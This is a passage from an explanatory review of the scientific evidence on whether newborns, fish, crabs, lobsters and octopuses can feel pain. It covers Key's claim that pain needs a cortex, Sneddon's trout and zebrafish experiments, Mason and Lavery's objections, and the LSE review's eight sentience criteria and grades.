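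A low score is even weaker evidence that an animal feels nothing. Newborn babies would fail nearly every test described here. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on them with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed babies' brains were too immature for pain. Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues (1987) gave randomly chosen premature babies a strong opioid during heart surgery, in addition to the standard light anaesthetic. The babies who didn't get the opioid released far more stress hormones and had more complications afterwards. Sezgi Goksan and colleagues (2015) later poked the feet of newborns in a brain scanner and saw activity in 18 of the 20 regions that respond in adults. Stress hormones and scans can't prove that a baby feels pain, but hardly anyone now doubts it, and nobody thinks the answer depends on how well the baby does in cognitive tests.

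### Tasks that seem to need awareness

A more promising approach is the one that Browning and Birch recommend, looking for a cluster of abilities that conscious perception makes easier. Birch called the idea behind it the facilitation hypothesis in 2020, and suggested three members of the cluster:

- **Trace conditioning**, the task with a tone and a delayed puff of air. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) found that when there was a gap between the two, only people who noticed the connection learned to blink in time. When tone and puff overlapped, people learned whether they noticed or not.
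- **Rapid reversal learning**. Eoin Travers and colleagues (2018) found that people adjusted quickly to a new rule about what a visual cue predicted only if they could consciously see the cue.
- **Cross-modal learning**, which links information from different senses. Nathan Faivre and colleagues (2014) found that people could combine a number they didn't consciously see with one they didn't consciously hear, but only if they had first practised with numbers they could see and hear.

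Birch also proposes testing whether a procedure that removes awareness in people, such as hiding one picture with another, disables the whole cluster of abilities at once. Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) did something similar with a single task. A cue flashed on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the other. People who could see the cue learned to look away from it and found the target faster. When the cue was too brief to see, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal, which is hard to explain if all their vision is unconscious.

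The main objection is that a stronger brain signal, rather than awareness, may be what helps with learning. A picture that people consciously see usually produces a stronger signal in the brain than one they don't. If the stronger signal is enough, an animal could have the whole cluster, and lose it when the signal is weakened, without being conscious of anything. Patients with severe brain injuries show how hard this is to settle. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) found trace conditioning in some people diagnosed as vegetative, but not in healthy people under anaesthetic. Either those patients had some awareness that doctors had missed, or trace conditioning doesn't require awareness.

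### Learning without limits

Ginsburg and Jablonka start from evolution instead of laboratory comparisons. They look for a single ability that would require everything else consciousness involves, and choose what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a stripe together with a smell, when neither means anything alone. It can link events that are separated in time, build one association on another, and revise what it has learned when something good turns bad. It could learn a practically endless number of things this way.

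To do this, they argue, an animal must combine features into one object, attend to some things over others, hold information over time, distinguish itself from the world, and weigh good against bad in a common system. Most researchers would list these among the hallmarks of consciousness. Because the list includes weighing good against bad, the proposal is more relevant to suffering than a test of conscious vision. Ginsburg and Jablonka find signs of the ability in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives, and suggest it first evolved in the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago. But researchers have seldom tested every component in one species, so many of these attributions combine results from related animals.

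Ginsburg and Jablonka assume that an animal with every function on the list is conscious. Learning experiments can't test that assumption, so a sceptic can accept that an animal has all the functions and still deny that it feels anything. A lack of unlimited associative learning wouldn't show that an animal is unconscious either. Clark and Squire also tested people with severe amnesia, who could not learn the connection between the tone and the puff across the gap but were awake and could talk about what they felt.

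## Fish pain and the claim that pain needs a cortex

Some scientists think that no test of behaviour could show that a fish feels pain, because fish lack a cortex, the part of the brain that produces pain in people. Whether they are right matters because farms and fisheries kill more than a trillion fish a year, according to *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain* (Emam and Patil, 2026).

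James Rose, a neuroscientist at the University of Wyoming, made this argument in 2002. Brian Key, a neurobiologist at the University of Queensland, developed it in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014) and *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016). It runs as follows:

1. In humans, feeling pain depends on the cortex.
2. Among vertebrates, the same function depends on the same kind of structure.
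3. Fish have no cortex, and no other structure organised like one.
4. Therefore, fish do not feel pain.

Key links structure with function by pointing out that in every vertebrate, from fish to humans, smell depends on the olfactory bulbs, and swimming or walking depends on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. He then lists the features he thinks the cortex needs to produce feeling: separate regions for different senses, maps of the body and the visual field, several layers, narrow columns of cells that work together, and strong connections within and between regions. These connections let signals loop back from one region to another. Using magnetic pulses to disturb the signals returning to the first visual area of the cortex also disrupts people's awareness of what they are looking at.

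The journal *Animal Sentience* published dozens of replies to Key's 2016 article. Mason and Lavery found in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that 83% of 43 responses took no firm position on whether fish feel pain. Striedter wrote in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain* (2016) that he could not see how scientists had drawn such different conclusions from essentially the same data, and he suspected that some had made up their minds beforehand.

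### People with a damaged or missing cortex

Damage to the cortex can change pain without eliminating it. Markus Ploner and colleagues (1999) tested a man whose stroke had damaged the areas that process touch from his left hand. When they heated the hand with a laser, he found the sensation clearly unpleasant, but he could not describe it or say where it was, except that it was somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2016) found that a patient still felt pain despite extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula and the anterior cingulate, two other cortical areas linked to pain. Haikonen (2016), in a commentary on Key, notes that the areas Key lists are also active when a person is not in pain.

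Both patients still had a lot of cortex, but children with hydranencephaly have almost none. Fluid fills most of the space where the two halves of the cerebrum should be, usually because of damage before birth, while the brainstem is largely intact. In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described a week he had spent with five such children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. The children were awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when upset. When a familiar adult played with them, they could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness by itself.

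Some cortex usually survives in these children, and a sceptic could attribute any feelings they have to it. Merker replied that their abilities do not match the surviving tissue. They usually hear better than they see, although more visual cortex than auditory cortex tends to survive. The objection that smiling and crying might occur without feeling is harder to answer. Chicks still give distress calls when cold after researchers remove their forebrains, and few scientists take this as proof that the chicks feel cold.

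The children's behaviour is richer than a chick's calls, and it would be reckless to operate on such a child without an anaesthetic. But the children cannot say what they feel, so their behaviour doesn't refute the claim that human pain needs a cortex. It does show how little direct evidence the claim has. Research on adults can establish that the cortex normally takes part in pain, which is a weaker claim than that pain needs a cortex. A brain that has developed without a cortex may also work differently from one that loses its cortex later.

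### Birds and the fish pallium

Birds have no six-layered neocortex, yet Key accepts that they probably have conscious experiences. He argues that separate regions of a bird's pallium work like the layers of a cortex, with columns running across them. In later work that supports him, Andreas Nieder and colleagues (2020) trained two crows to report whether they had seen a faint flash. They found neurons in the pallium whose later activity followed the bird's report more closely than the brightness of the flash.

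Anyone who accepts that birds can feel pain cannot rule fish out just because they lack a mammalian cortex. Key (2016) complained that some critics had misread him as saying that no animal without a human cortex could feel pain. His argument that fish don't feel pain rests on how their pallium is organised. He says it has no layers and processes visual information diffusely instead of in a series of connected maps. The midbrain of some fish does have layers and column-like units, but in his view it lacks the looping connections.

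The anatomy is less settled than this suggests. Trinh and colleagues (2016) reported hidden layers and columns in part of the pallium of a weakly electric fish. One of them, Leonard Maler, had co-written a study that Key cited as evidence that such organisation was absent. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) describes the fish pallium as the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, both inherited from a common ancestor. One part of the pallium supports map-like memories of places, as the hippocampus does in mammals, and zebrafish have neurons there that fire when the fish is in particular locations. Another part, possibly equivalent to the mammalian amygdala, is needed for learned fear.

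These findings undermine the view that fish behaviour is only reflex. They don't show that the pallium produces pain, since a structure can change its function over 400 million years, and a role in remembering places doesn't imply a role in suffering. Rey Planellas and colleagues also cite theories on which the brainstem's monitoring of the body is enough for awareness. Fish have nearly all the structures these theories require. Someone who accepts such a theory has little reason to require a cortex.

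No one knows which of Key's five features matter, or how much of each an animal would need. Brown (2016) objects that Key's reasoning would also show that fish cannot learn, though they plainly can. Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, replies that his opponents' alternative routes to pain are purely hypothetical. This is fair, but Key's second premise is also a hypothesis. Smell and locomotion support it only if pain resembles them, and they differ from pain in that we can check whether a fish can smell or swim without knowing what it feels.

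The opposing idea, which philosophers call multiple realisation, is that the same function can have several physical forms. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch, for example, both keep time. Matthias Michel (2019), in *Fish and microchips*, doubts that this reply can settle the matter either. A defender of fish pain needs a principle that explains why it is plausible that a fish could feel pain with different tissue but implausible that a thermostat could. Anyone can check whether a watch keeps time, but choosing a principle for pain already requires a view about which systems feel it. Michel's objection leaves the cortex argument unproven but gives no positive reason to think that fish feel pain. Most researchers have looked for such reasons in how fish respond to injury.

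### Acid, venom and morphine

Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003, *Do fishes have nociceptors?*) recorded signals from the nerve that serves the face in anaesthetised rainbow trout. They found 58 receptors and classified 22 of them as nociceptors. They then injected the lips of other trout with acetic acid or bee venom, both of which hurt people. Control fish received salt water or were only handled.

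*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021) reports that the fish in every group breathed faster and stopped eating, but the effects were larger and lasted longer after acid or venom. These fish took almost three times as long as the controls to start feeding again, according to *Trout trauma puts anglers on the hook?*, which reproduces publicity for the study. They also rocked from side to side on their fins, and the acid group rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls. Their general swimming and use of a shelter did not change. The study's paper concluded only that the results suggested "discomfort", while the publicity said they met the criteria for animal pain.

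In *The evidence for pain in fish* (2003), Sneddon tested whether morphine would reduce the effects of an acid injection on trout. The acid almost doubled the rate at which the trout beat their gill covers, compared with a rise of 30% in controls. Morphine significantly reduced the gill beats, as well as the fish's rocking and rubbing. *Novel Object Test* (2003) used the fact that trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects. After an acid injection they were less wary, as if the injury had distracted them, and morphine restored their caution.

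Critics objected that the injections were large for such small fish. Newby and Stevens (2008) injected trout with acid and did not see the rocking or rubbing, which Sneddon attributed to differences in method. In *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* (2014), similar treatment had much weaker effects. The species may differ, but a sign that appears in one laboratory's trout and barely in cod is weak evidence for conclusions about some 30,000 species of fish.

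The morphine result is also hard to interpret, because morphine acts at several levels of the nervous system and nobody had shown where it acted in the trout. Key cites experiments in which rats with an irritant in a paw still licked and shook it after surgery had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. Morphine reduced this behaviour only in rats whose forebrain was still connected. Mason and Lavery cite other experiments in which morphine weakened a simple reflex, flicking the tail away from something harmful, even in rats with a severed spinal cord. These results are compatible, because morphine can dampen a brief reflex in the spinal cord while its effect on longer-lasting behaviour may require the forebrain.

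The trout's rubbing seems closer to the rats' licking than to a tail flick. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of morphine on trout with and without a forebrain. If the drug worked only in the intact fish, their reaction would look more like the response that depends on the forebrain in rats.

### The zebrafish that changed chambers

Sneddon described another experiment in 2012. Zebrafish preferred a chamber with gravel and plants to a bare one. She then dissolved lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the water of the bare chamber. Fish injected with acid now spent most of their time in the bare chamber, while fish injected with salt water stayed in the one with plants.

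This is stronger evidence than the rubbing, because the injured fish gave up something they liked to get relief. A reflex can explain why an animal moves away from harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would enter a worse room to get an anaesthetic. Advocates therefore often mention that fish seek painkillers, as the forum post *Fish feel pain* does. But the result appeared only as a short description in a review, and Mason and Lavery still listed it as unpublished in 2022. They add that animals can learn to approach a place where harmful signals are weaker without being aware of anything. An experiment this important to the argument needs a full report and a repeat by another laboratory.

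### A list of criteria

In 2014 Sneddon, Robert Elwood, Shelley Adamo and Matthew Leach drew up criteria for judging whether an animal might feel pain. Among other things, the animal should have nociceptors connected to a central nervous system, and its brain should process their signals in regions that also handle motivation and learning. It should respond to injury with more than a simple reflex, for example by limping or by rubbing or guarding the wound, and painkillers should reduce this response.

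The remaining criteria concern what the animal wants after an injury. It might take a painkiller when one is available, or accept a disadvantage to get one. It might respond less to other important things, such as a predator, or learn to avoid the place where it was hurt. It might also make a motivational trade-off, weighing the harm against something it wants. Millsopp and Laming (2008) found this in goldfish that received shocks in the part of the tank where they were fed. Stronger shocks kept the fish away more, but hungrier fish went in more often.

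An animal doesn't have to be clever to meet these criteria. Pain is useful to an animal because it changes the animal's priorities, and the criteria are meant to detect that change. A goldfish can decide that it is hungry enough to risk a shock without recognising itself or planning ahead. Sneddon and her colleagues didn't claim that meeting any one criterion proves pain, but they treated the evidence as stronger when an animal meets many. British researchers later drew on the list when they wrote eight criteria for crabs and octopuses.

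### The same signs without feeling

Mason and Lavery make the most serious methodological objection to this approach. They treat fish as sentient in their own work, as a precaution, but they aren't convinced by the evidence. They argue that a good sign of pain should be absent in things that feel nothing, so they looked at how such things respond to harm. Their comparison group consists of plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain (called decerebrate), and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. Many of the accepted signs of pain turned up:

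| Sign of pain | Example in fish | Example where feeling is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Tending the wound | Trout rub their lips after acid | Decerebrate rats lick or bite the injured spot |
| A weaker reaction after a painkiller | Morphine reduces rubbing in trout | Lidocaine weakens the closing of a mimosa's leaves near a lit match |
| Behaviour that changes with hunger | Hungry goldfish risk more shocks | Decerebrate rats take in more sugar solution when hungry |
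| Learning that a signal predicts harm | Goldfish flee when a light comes on before a shock | Sleeping people learn to link a signal with something unpleasant |
| Learning to avoid harm | Fish learn where to swim to escape a shock | Rats with a severed spinal cord learn to keep a leg raised to avoid one |

Mason and Lavery conclude that a fish could show all these responses without being sentient. In their view, even a long list of such responses isn't evidence of sentience if each is as likely without awareness as with it.

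The objection is strong against anyone who presents such a list as proof. But the items may still be useful evidence, because a sign that sometimes occurs without feeling may be more common with it. Suppose 90% of animals that feel pain tend their wounds, and so do 45% of those that don't. Seeing an animal tend its wound would then double the odds that it feels pain. Nobody knows the real percentages, though, and a few striking cases in decerebrate rats and plants aren't enough to estimate them.

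The table also pairs behaviours that are only loosely alike. For example, it pairs a hungry rat taking in more sugar, which only requires adjusting one response, with a hungry goldfish entering a shock zone, which requires weighing one need against another. Decerebrate rats react dramatically to a harmful stimulus, but they go back to grooming as soon as it stops, without prolonged licking or any attempt to avoid the experimenter. The acid-injected trout, by contrast, took much longer than the controls to start eating again, though acid left in the lip may have kept stimulating the nerves.

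The choice of comparison group is also somewhat circular. Anyone who calls a decerebrate rat unfeeling assumes that mammals need a forebrain to feel, which supporters of the midbrain theories may deny. Mason and Lavery acknowledge the disagreement and reply that research guidelines are already based on the same assumption. Those guidelines generally treat decerebrate mammals as free of pain, so they don't require anaesthetic for further surgery. But they do require it for mammals that have lost only the cortex and kept deeper structures such as the thalamus. This requirement may simply be a precaution, but it shows that the guidelines are not based on the assumption that pain needs a cortex.

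### Tests that might discriminate better

Mason and Lavery instead want tests that subjects without awareness fail. A promising candidate is learning a new, arbitrary action to gain a reward or escape harm, rather than adjusting a reflex. Rats that had lost only the cortex could learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, but decerebrate rats could not. If this kind of learning turned out to require feeling, the success of the rats without a cortex would count against Key's claim that pain needs one.

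Fish can also learn to act for rewards. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. A barramundi learned to swim ten feet to touch a target it associated with food. Nobody knows whether such learning requires conscious feeling, even in people. Mason and Lavery propose testing this by letting volunteers choose between a lever, a button and a switch, one of which delivers rewards too faint for them to notice. If people never learned to prefer that option, the goldfish's learning would be much better evidence of conscious feeling.

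Researchers could also train fish to signal an internal state, as animals are trained to do in drug research. Rats trained to press a particular lever when they had an alcohol hangover also pressed it during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour time shift resembling jet lag. With fish, researchers should require more than 90% accuracy, penalise mistakes and let the animal decline to answer, to guard against guesses based on states it doesn't feel. Mason and Lavery also suggest a mirror test in which one of two marks hurts, because the cleaner wrasse's success with a painless mark isn't evidence about whether it feels pain.

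### Ten reasons for scepticism, and the replies

Ben Diggles and colleagues (2024), including Rose and Key, gave ten reasons to be sceptical about sentience and pain in fish and aquatic invertebrates. They say they support animal welfare but want it based on validated, measurable indicators. They cite experiments such as the one on cod, where injury had little effect, and warn that laws based on weak evidence could harm food production and have other unintended consequences.

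In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025), Elwood replies that the sceptics misreport their opponents. Diggles and colleagues wrote that two reviews had concluded that crustaceans are sentient and feel pain, but both reviews explicitly said that pain could not be proved. Elwood adds that Key has conceded that no single experiment could prove the absence of pain in fish, so everyone must accept that fish pain is possible. He is right, but "possible" covers anything from one chance in a million to near certainty, and the dispute is about how likely fish pain is.

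The sceptics are right that there is less evidence than the number of publications suggests. *A Kettle of Fish* (2022) found 349 articles from 1990 to 2020 that referred to feelings or related traits in fish. Only eight investigated whether fish have such states, and the rest assumed that they do. Those eight reported ten results, eight positive and two inconclusive. Rey Planellas and colleagues, who generally favour fish pain, concede that very few of the studies have been replicated in other species or settings.

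Official bodies have mostly chosen cautious wording. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (2026) quotes a European Food Safety Authority panel, which found evidence that some species have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". The 17 scientists and other scholars who wrote *Fish welfare in a changing world* disagree on several points, but all think fish welfare is important and that people can take practical steps to improve it.

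Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2025) estimated that a rainbow trout left to suffocate in air endures about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 minutes. This estimate assumes that trout feel pain. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, the expected duration is about 5 minutes per fish, which is still a strong reason to stun trout before slaughter if stunning is cheap and effective.

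## Crabs, lobsters and octopuses: eight criteria and a British law

Comparing brain anatomy is even less helpful for crabs and octopuses than for fish. A trout's brain has the same main divisions as a human's, but the brains of crabs and octopuses don't, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. In 2021 the British government had to decide whether a planned law on animal sentience should cover these animals. The environment department, Defra, had asked a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) about two groups of invertebrates, decapods and cephalopods. Decapods are about 15,000 species of crustacean, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. Cephalopods are about 750 species of mollusc, including octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses.

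Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. They began with seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics wrote in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some were too narrow for invertebrates. One required opioid receptors, for example, though an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to meet, including one that required only a response to harm that works like a human's. The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove would satisfy it. The team also used later work, including a 2014 list by Sneddon and colleagues, and arrived at eight criteria.

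### What each criterion is meant to rule out

The first four criteria concern the nervous system and the chemicals that act on it, and the last four concern behaviour.

1. The animal has nociceptors. This rules out very little, since worms have them too, and even a severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses. This rules out animals such as jellyfish, which have no central nervous system.
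3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions. This rules out an animal whose injured limb reacts by itself while the brain receives no signal. Octopuses make this a real possibility, because they have about 300 million neurons in the nerve cords of their arms and only 170 million in the brain.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, drugs for anxiety or depression, or the animal's own equivalent chemicals change its response to harm in the way they would if they reduced suffering. This rules out responses that such chemicals leave untouched.
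5. The animal makes motivational trade-offs, weighing harm against reward. This rules out a fixed reflex, which would be the same whatever the animal stood to gain. The team also wanted to exclude simple kinds of flexibility. A hungry nematode worm tolerates more danger, but only because hunger dampens its detection of threats.
6. It shows flexible self-protection, such as tending or guarding a wound. This rules out a general state of alarm, because the animal has to direct its behaviour at the injured spot.
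7. It learns to associate harm with a neutral signal, or learns a new way to avoid harm. This rules out habituation and sensitisation, in which an animal merely responds less or more to something it has met before. Sea anemones can do both without a brain.
8. When injured, it values pain relief. It might learn to give itself a drug, prefer a place where it can get one, or put the drug ahead of food. This rules out the possibility that the drug merely makes the animal sluggish, since a sluggish animal has no reason to seek the drug.

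Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria. Birch and colleagues say that jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any. The researchers find it particularly compelling evidence of sentience when an animal values pain relief, but they regard having nociceptors as only a small part of any case.

### From evidence to grades

The team rated how confident it was that each group of animals meets each criterion. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means the team was convinced although some doubt remained. "Medium" means the team had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or doesn't exist. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that the animal probably fails the criterion.

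Only high and very high ratings count towards the overall grade:

| Criteria rated high or very high | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong |
| 5–6 | Strong |
| 3–4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the other criteria are not met |

The next table gives the ratings (VH for very high, H for high, M for medium, L for low and VL for very low) and the grades that follow from them.

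| Group | Nociceptors | Integrating brain | Connections | Effect of drugs | Trade-offs | Self-protection | Learning | Values relief | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | VH | VH | H | H | M | VH | VH | H | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | H | VH | H | L | M | M | VH | L | Substantial |
| Squid | H | VH | H | L | M | L | H | L | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | H | L | L | L | L | L | M | VL | Unknown |
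| True crabs | H | VH | L | VH | L | VH | H | VL | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | H | VH | L | L | M | H | L | VL | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | H | VH | L | VH | L | L | M | VL | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | H | VH | L | L | L | L | M | VL | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | H | VH | L | M | L | M | L | VL | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | H | L | L | M | L | L | L | VL | Unknown |

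In the foreword, Nicola Clayton calls the evidence for caridean shrimps "substantial", but their two high ratings count only as "some" evidence. Penaeid shrimps, the family that includes the main farmed species, have only one high rating, and researchers had barely studied them.

The team did not have high confidence that any group failed any criterion. Birch and colleagues explain that Defra had chosen these animals because they were plausible candidates for sentience, and that a review of jellyfish might have found clear failures.

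### Hermit crabs in wired shells

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and will swap a poor one for a better one. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, at Queen's University Belfast, used this preference to test whether a crab's reaction to an electric shock is only a reflex. They put some crabs in periwinkle shells and others in top shells, which the species likes less. Wires inside each shell delivered gradually stronger shocks to the crab's soft abdomen.

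On average, crabs left the top shells at 15.0 volts and the periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts. In another experiment, where every shock was 8 volts, 8 of 22 crabs left top shells and 4 of 33 left periwinkle shells. Elwood and Appel concluded that the crabs were weighing the shock against the value of the shell.

Both results are statistically fragile. If shell type made no difference, chance alone would produce a voltage gap at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction, about 4.7% of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5%. The more usual calculation, which counts gaps in either direction, gives 9.3%, which most researchers would not call significant. The shells also differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed more closely against crabs in top shells and given them a stronger shock.

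*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Elwood's own review of the field, reports that crabs first twitched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell. This partly addresses the worry about shell shape, because if the top shells had delivered much stronger shocks, crabs in them should have twitched at a lower voltage.

In 2016 Elwood and Barry Magee tried to find a trade-off that did not depend on the shell. They gave shocks to hermit crabs in water that smelled of a predator, where leaving the shell would be riskier. The smell did not change the average voltage at which crabs left, but it made them less likely to leave at all. Elwood counts this as a trade-off. Birch and colleagues were less sure, because a strong smell of mussel, a food, had the same effect. They gave hermit crabs only a medium rating for trade-offs.

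Later work on shore crabs, which normally hide from bright light, provides better evidence. Stuart Barr and Elwood gave crabs a dark shelter in which they received shocks of 0, 6 or 12 volts, and varied the brightness outside. After fifteen trials, crabs were more likely to enter when the light was bright and the shock was weak. They had to remember the shock and weigh it against the light they could see, which is hard to explain as one reflex suppressing another.

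Shocks also had lasting effects on hermit crabs. The researchers later offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed in their own during the shocks. These crabs were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs, and they inspected the new shell less carefully first. Some of these differences were still present after 24 hours. A reflex would have ended long before then, but a prolonged change in motivation could in principle occur without feeling.

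### Pain relief for octopuses

The octopus experiment tested whether an injured animal values relief. Robyn Crook, a biologist at San Francisco State University, used Bock's pygmy octopus, whose body is less than 2 cm long without the arms. Each octopus first explored a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and Crook noted which one it preferred.

The next day she injected eight octopuses under the skin of one arm with dilute acetic acid and seven others with salt water, all under light sedation and outside the tank. Once each animal had recovered, she confined it to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When the octopuses could choose again several hours later, those injected with acid avoided the chamber they had liked, while the others hadn't changed their preference. Since the injections took place elsewhere, the octopuses that avoided the chamber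 had apparently linked it with the state they were in while confined there.

In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid or salt water and kept them in the chamber they preferred for 20 minutes. She then injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine at the same spot and moved them to the chamber they had liked less. The acid group came to prefer this chamber. The salt-water group didn't, so the lidocaine wasn't attractive in itself.

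The octopuses also groomed the injection site and stripped away a little skin with their beaks. Lidocaine stopped the grooming. In separate recordings, acid produced prolonged activity in the nerves that run from the arms to the brain, and lidocaine stopped that too.

This is the most persuasive single experiment on pain in an invertebrate, because its different measures agree and the salt-water groups rule out several simple explanations. But no octopus received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine, a gap that *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* credits Schnell and colleagues with identifying. With only two end chambers to choose from, an octopus that avoids the one where it was in pain will tend to end up in the other, whether or not it found relief there. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that octopuses avoid a place linked with injury than that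 they seek one linked with relief. Each group also had only seven or eight animals.

### Failed replications and missing tests

In 2008 Barr and colleagues brushed acetic acid or caustic soda on one antenna of each of many prawns. The prawns groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank, but did so less if the antenna had first been treated with benzocaine, another local anaesthetic. The benzocaine itself was evidently unpleasant, since half of the 72 prawns that received it flipped their tails to escape. They may therefore have groomed less afterwards because they were tired.

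Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes (2010) ran a similar experiment on two species of shrimp and one of crayfish, and saw no extra grooming or rubbing. Elwood replies that this was not a true replication, because Puri and Faulkes had 17 to 24 animals in each comparison against his team's 144, used hydrochloric instead of acetic acid, and did not test whether an anaesthetic reduced the response. These objections are reasonable, but a reaction that depends on the species and the acid can't support claims about shrimps in general.

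Experiments on learning have also given mixed results. In 1992 a team in Buenos Aires gave crabs shocks in a light chamber and gave a comparison group the same shocks in a dark one. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light took longer than the comparison group to enter the light chamber, so the delay wasn't just a general effect of shocks. Magee and Elwood trained shore crabs with one safe shelter and one that gave shocks, presenting them one at a time. When the crabs later had to choose, 36 went to the safe shelter and 30 to the other, which is consistent with guessing. Birch and colleagues consider this task harder because the crabs had to remember each shelter and compare them later. They still gave true crabs a high rating for learning.

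The evidence from morphine has become weaker. In experiments in the 1980s, morphine reduced crabs' defensive reactions to shock, and a drug that blocks opioids reversed the effect. Barr and Elwood later found that shore crabs given morphine went limp, so they may have been unable to react. In Barr and Elwood (2024), *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, crabs injected with acid in one leg rubbed the leg, held it off the floor and sometimes shed it, and morphine made no difference. Elwood argues that crustaceans might dampen pain with other chemicals, but he admits that if morphine had worked, researchers would have cited that as evidence of pain.

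The very high rating for the effect of drugs on true crabs therefore looks generous. The equivalent rating for crayfish has better support. Pascal Fossat and colleagues (2014) exposed crayfish to electric fields, then let them explore a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed animals mostly avoided the light arms, but entered them again after receiving a drug prescribed for human anxiety. The study used 267 crayfish, and later experiments from the same laboratory found the same effect.

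The largest gap in the evidence concerns pain relief. Nobody had tested whether an injured decapod would seek it, so every decapod group has a very low rating in the last column of the table. Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio (2021), in *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, found the same gap using 17 criteria from Sneddon's team. Decapods met 14, and the other three, all about valuing pain relief, had never been tested. The experiment looks feasible because crayfish have already learned to give themselves amphetamine.

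### What the count leaves out

Adding up criteria treats them as equally important and independent. Birch and colleagues accept that they are not equally important, but call their scheme a rule of thumb and argue that numerical weights would be arbitrary. That is a fair reason not to calculate a precise score, but it doesn't address the overlap between criteria. An animal can't have nerves connecting its nociceptors to an integrating brain region unless it has both, so meeting the third criterion guarantees the first two. Anatomy alone can therefore earn a grade of "substantial". Squid come close to this, since three of their four high ratings are for the nervous system.

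In the foreword, Clayton also asks whether some criteria tend to go together, such as the two that involve painkillers. In octopuses, the high ratings for both depend on Crook's experiment, so the grade of "very strong" is less secure than seven high ratings suggest. If other laboratories failed to reproduce the experiment, octopuses would have five high ratings, and the evidence would still be graded "strong".

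A group can also get a low grade merely because nobody has studied it. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, published after the review, found that lidocaine reduced the grooming that followed an injection of acid. If this raised the ratings for drugs and self-protection to high, cuttlefish would go from four high ratings to six, enough for a grade of "strong".

The team recommended legal protection for all decapods and cephalopods, whatever their grade. Laws on vertebrates already work this way. Much of the evidence for mammals comes from laboratory rats, but the laws don't require separate proof for each species. Applying evidence from one species to another is convincing for close relatives, such as two families of crab, but less so for nautiluses, which lack the brain structures that other cephalopods use for learning and memory. The team also relied on relatives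 more for some ratings than for others. It gave squid a high rating for learning largely because octopuses and cuttlefish learn well, but it gave lobsters no similar credit for the fact that crabs tend their wounds.

Some low ratings may also obscure evidence that an animal fails a criterion. Crook and colleagues (2011) cut off part of an arm in squid and never saw them groom or guard the wound, though the squid could reach blindfolds close to it. The review team gave squid a low rating for self-protection instead of concluding that they fail the criterion. It had some reason to be cautious, because nerves all over a squid's body become more sensitive after an injury, so a squid might be in pain without being able to tell where. But this explanation would make it hard for any result to count against pain in squid.

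The most basic objection, which Mason and Lavery raised about fish, is that simple circuits might produce the same behaviour without feeling. In the 1980s two researchers reported that crabs could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks even after surgery had disconnected the brain. Birch and colleagues reject this result because the researchers had left out 40% of their data, and the effect disappeared when all the data were included. They concede that any set of signs could in principle occur without sentience, but argue that certainty is too much to demand when the animals might be suffering severely. In later work, the philosopher Simon Brown and Birch argue that how much a trade-off matters depends on its type and on the neural mechanism behind it, so an animal's choices alone may not be enough to show sentience.

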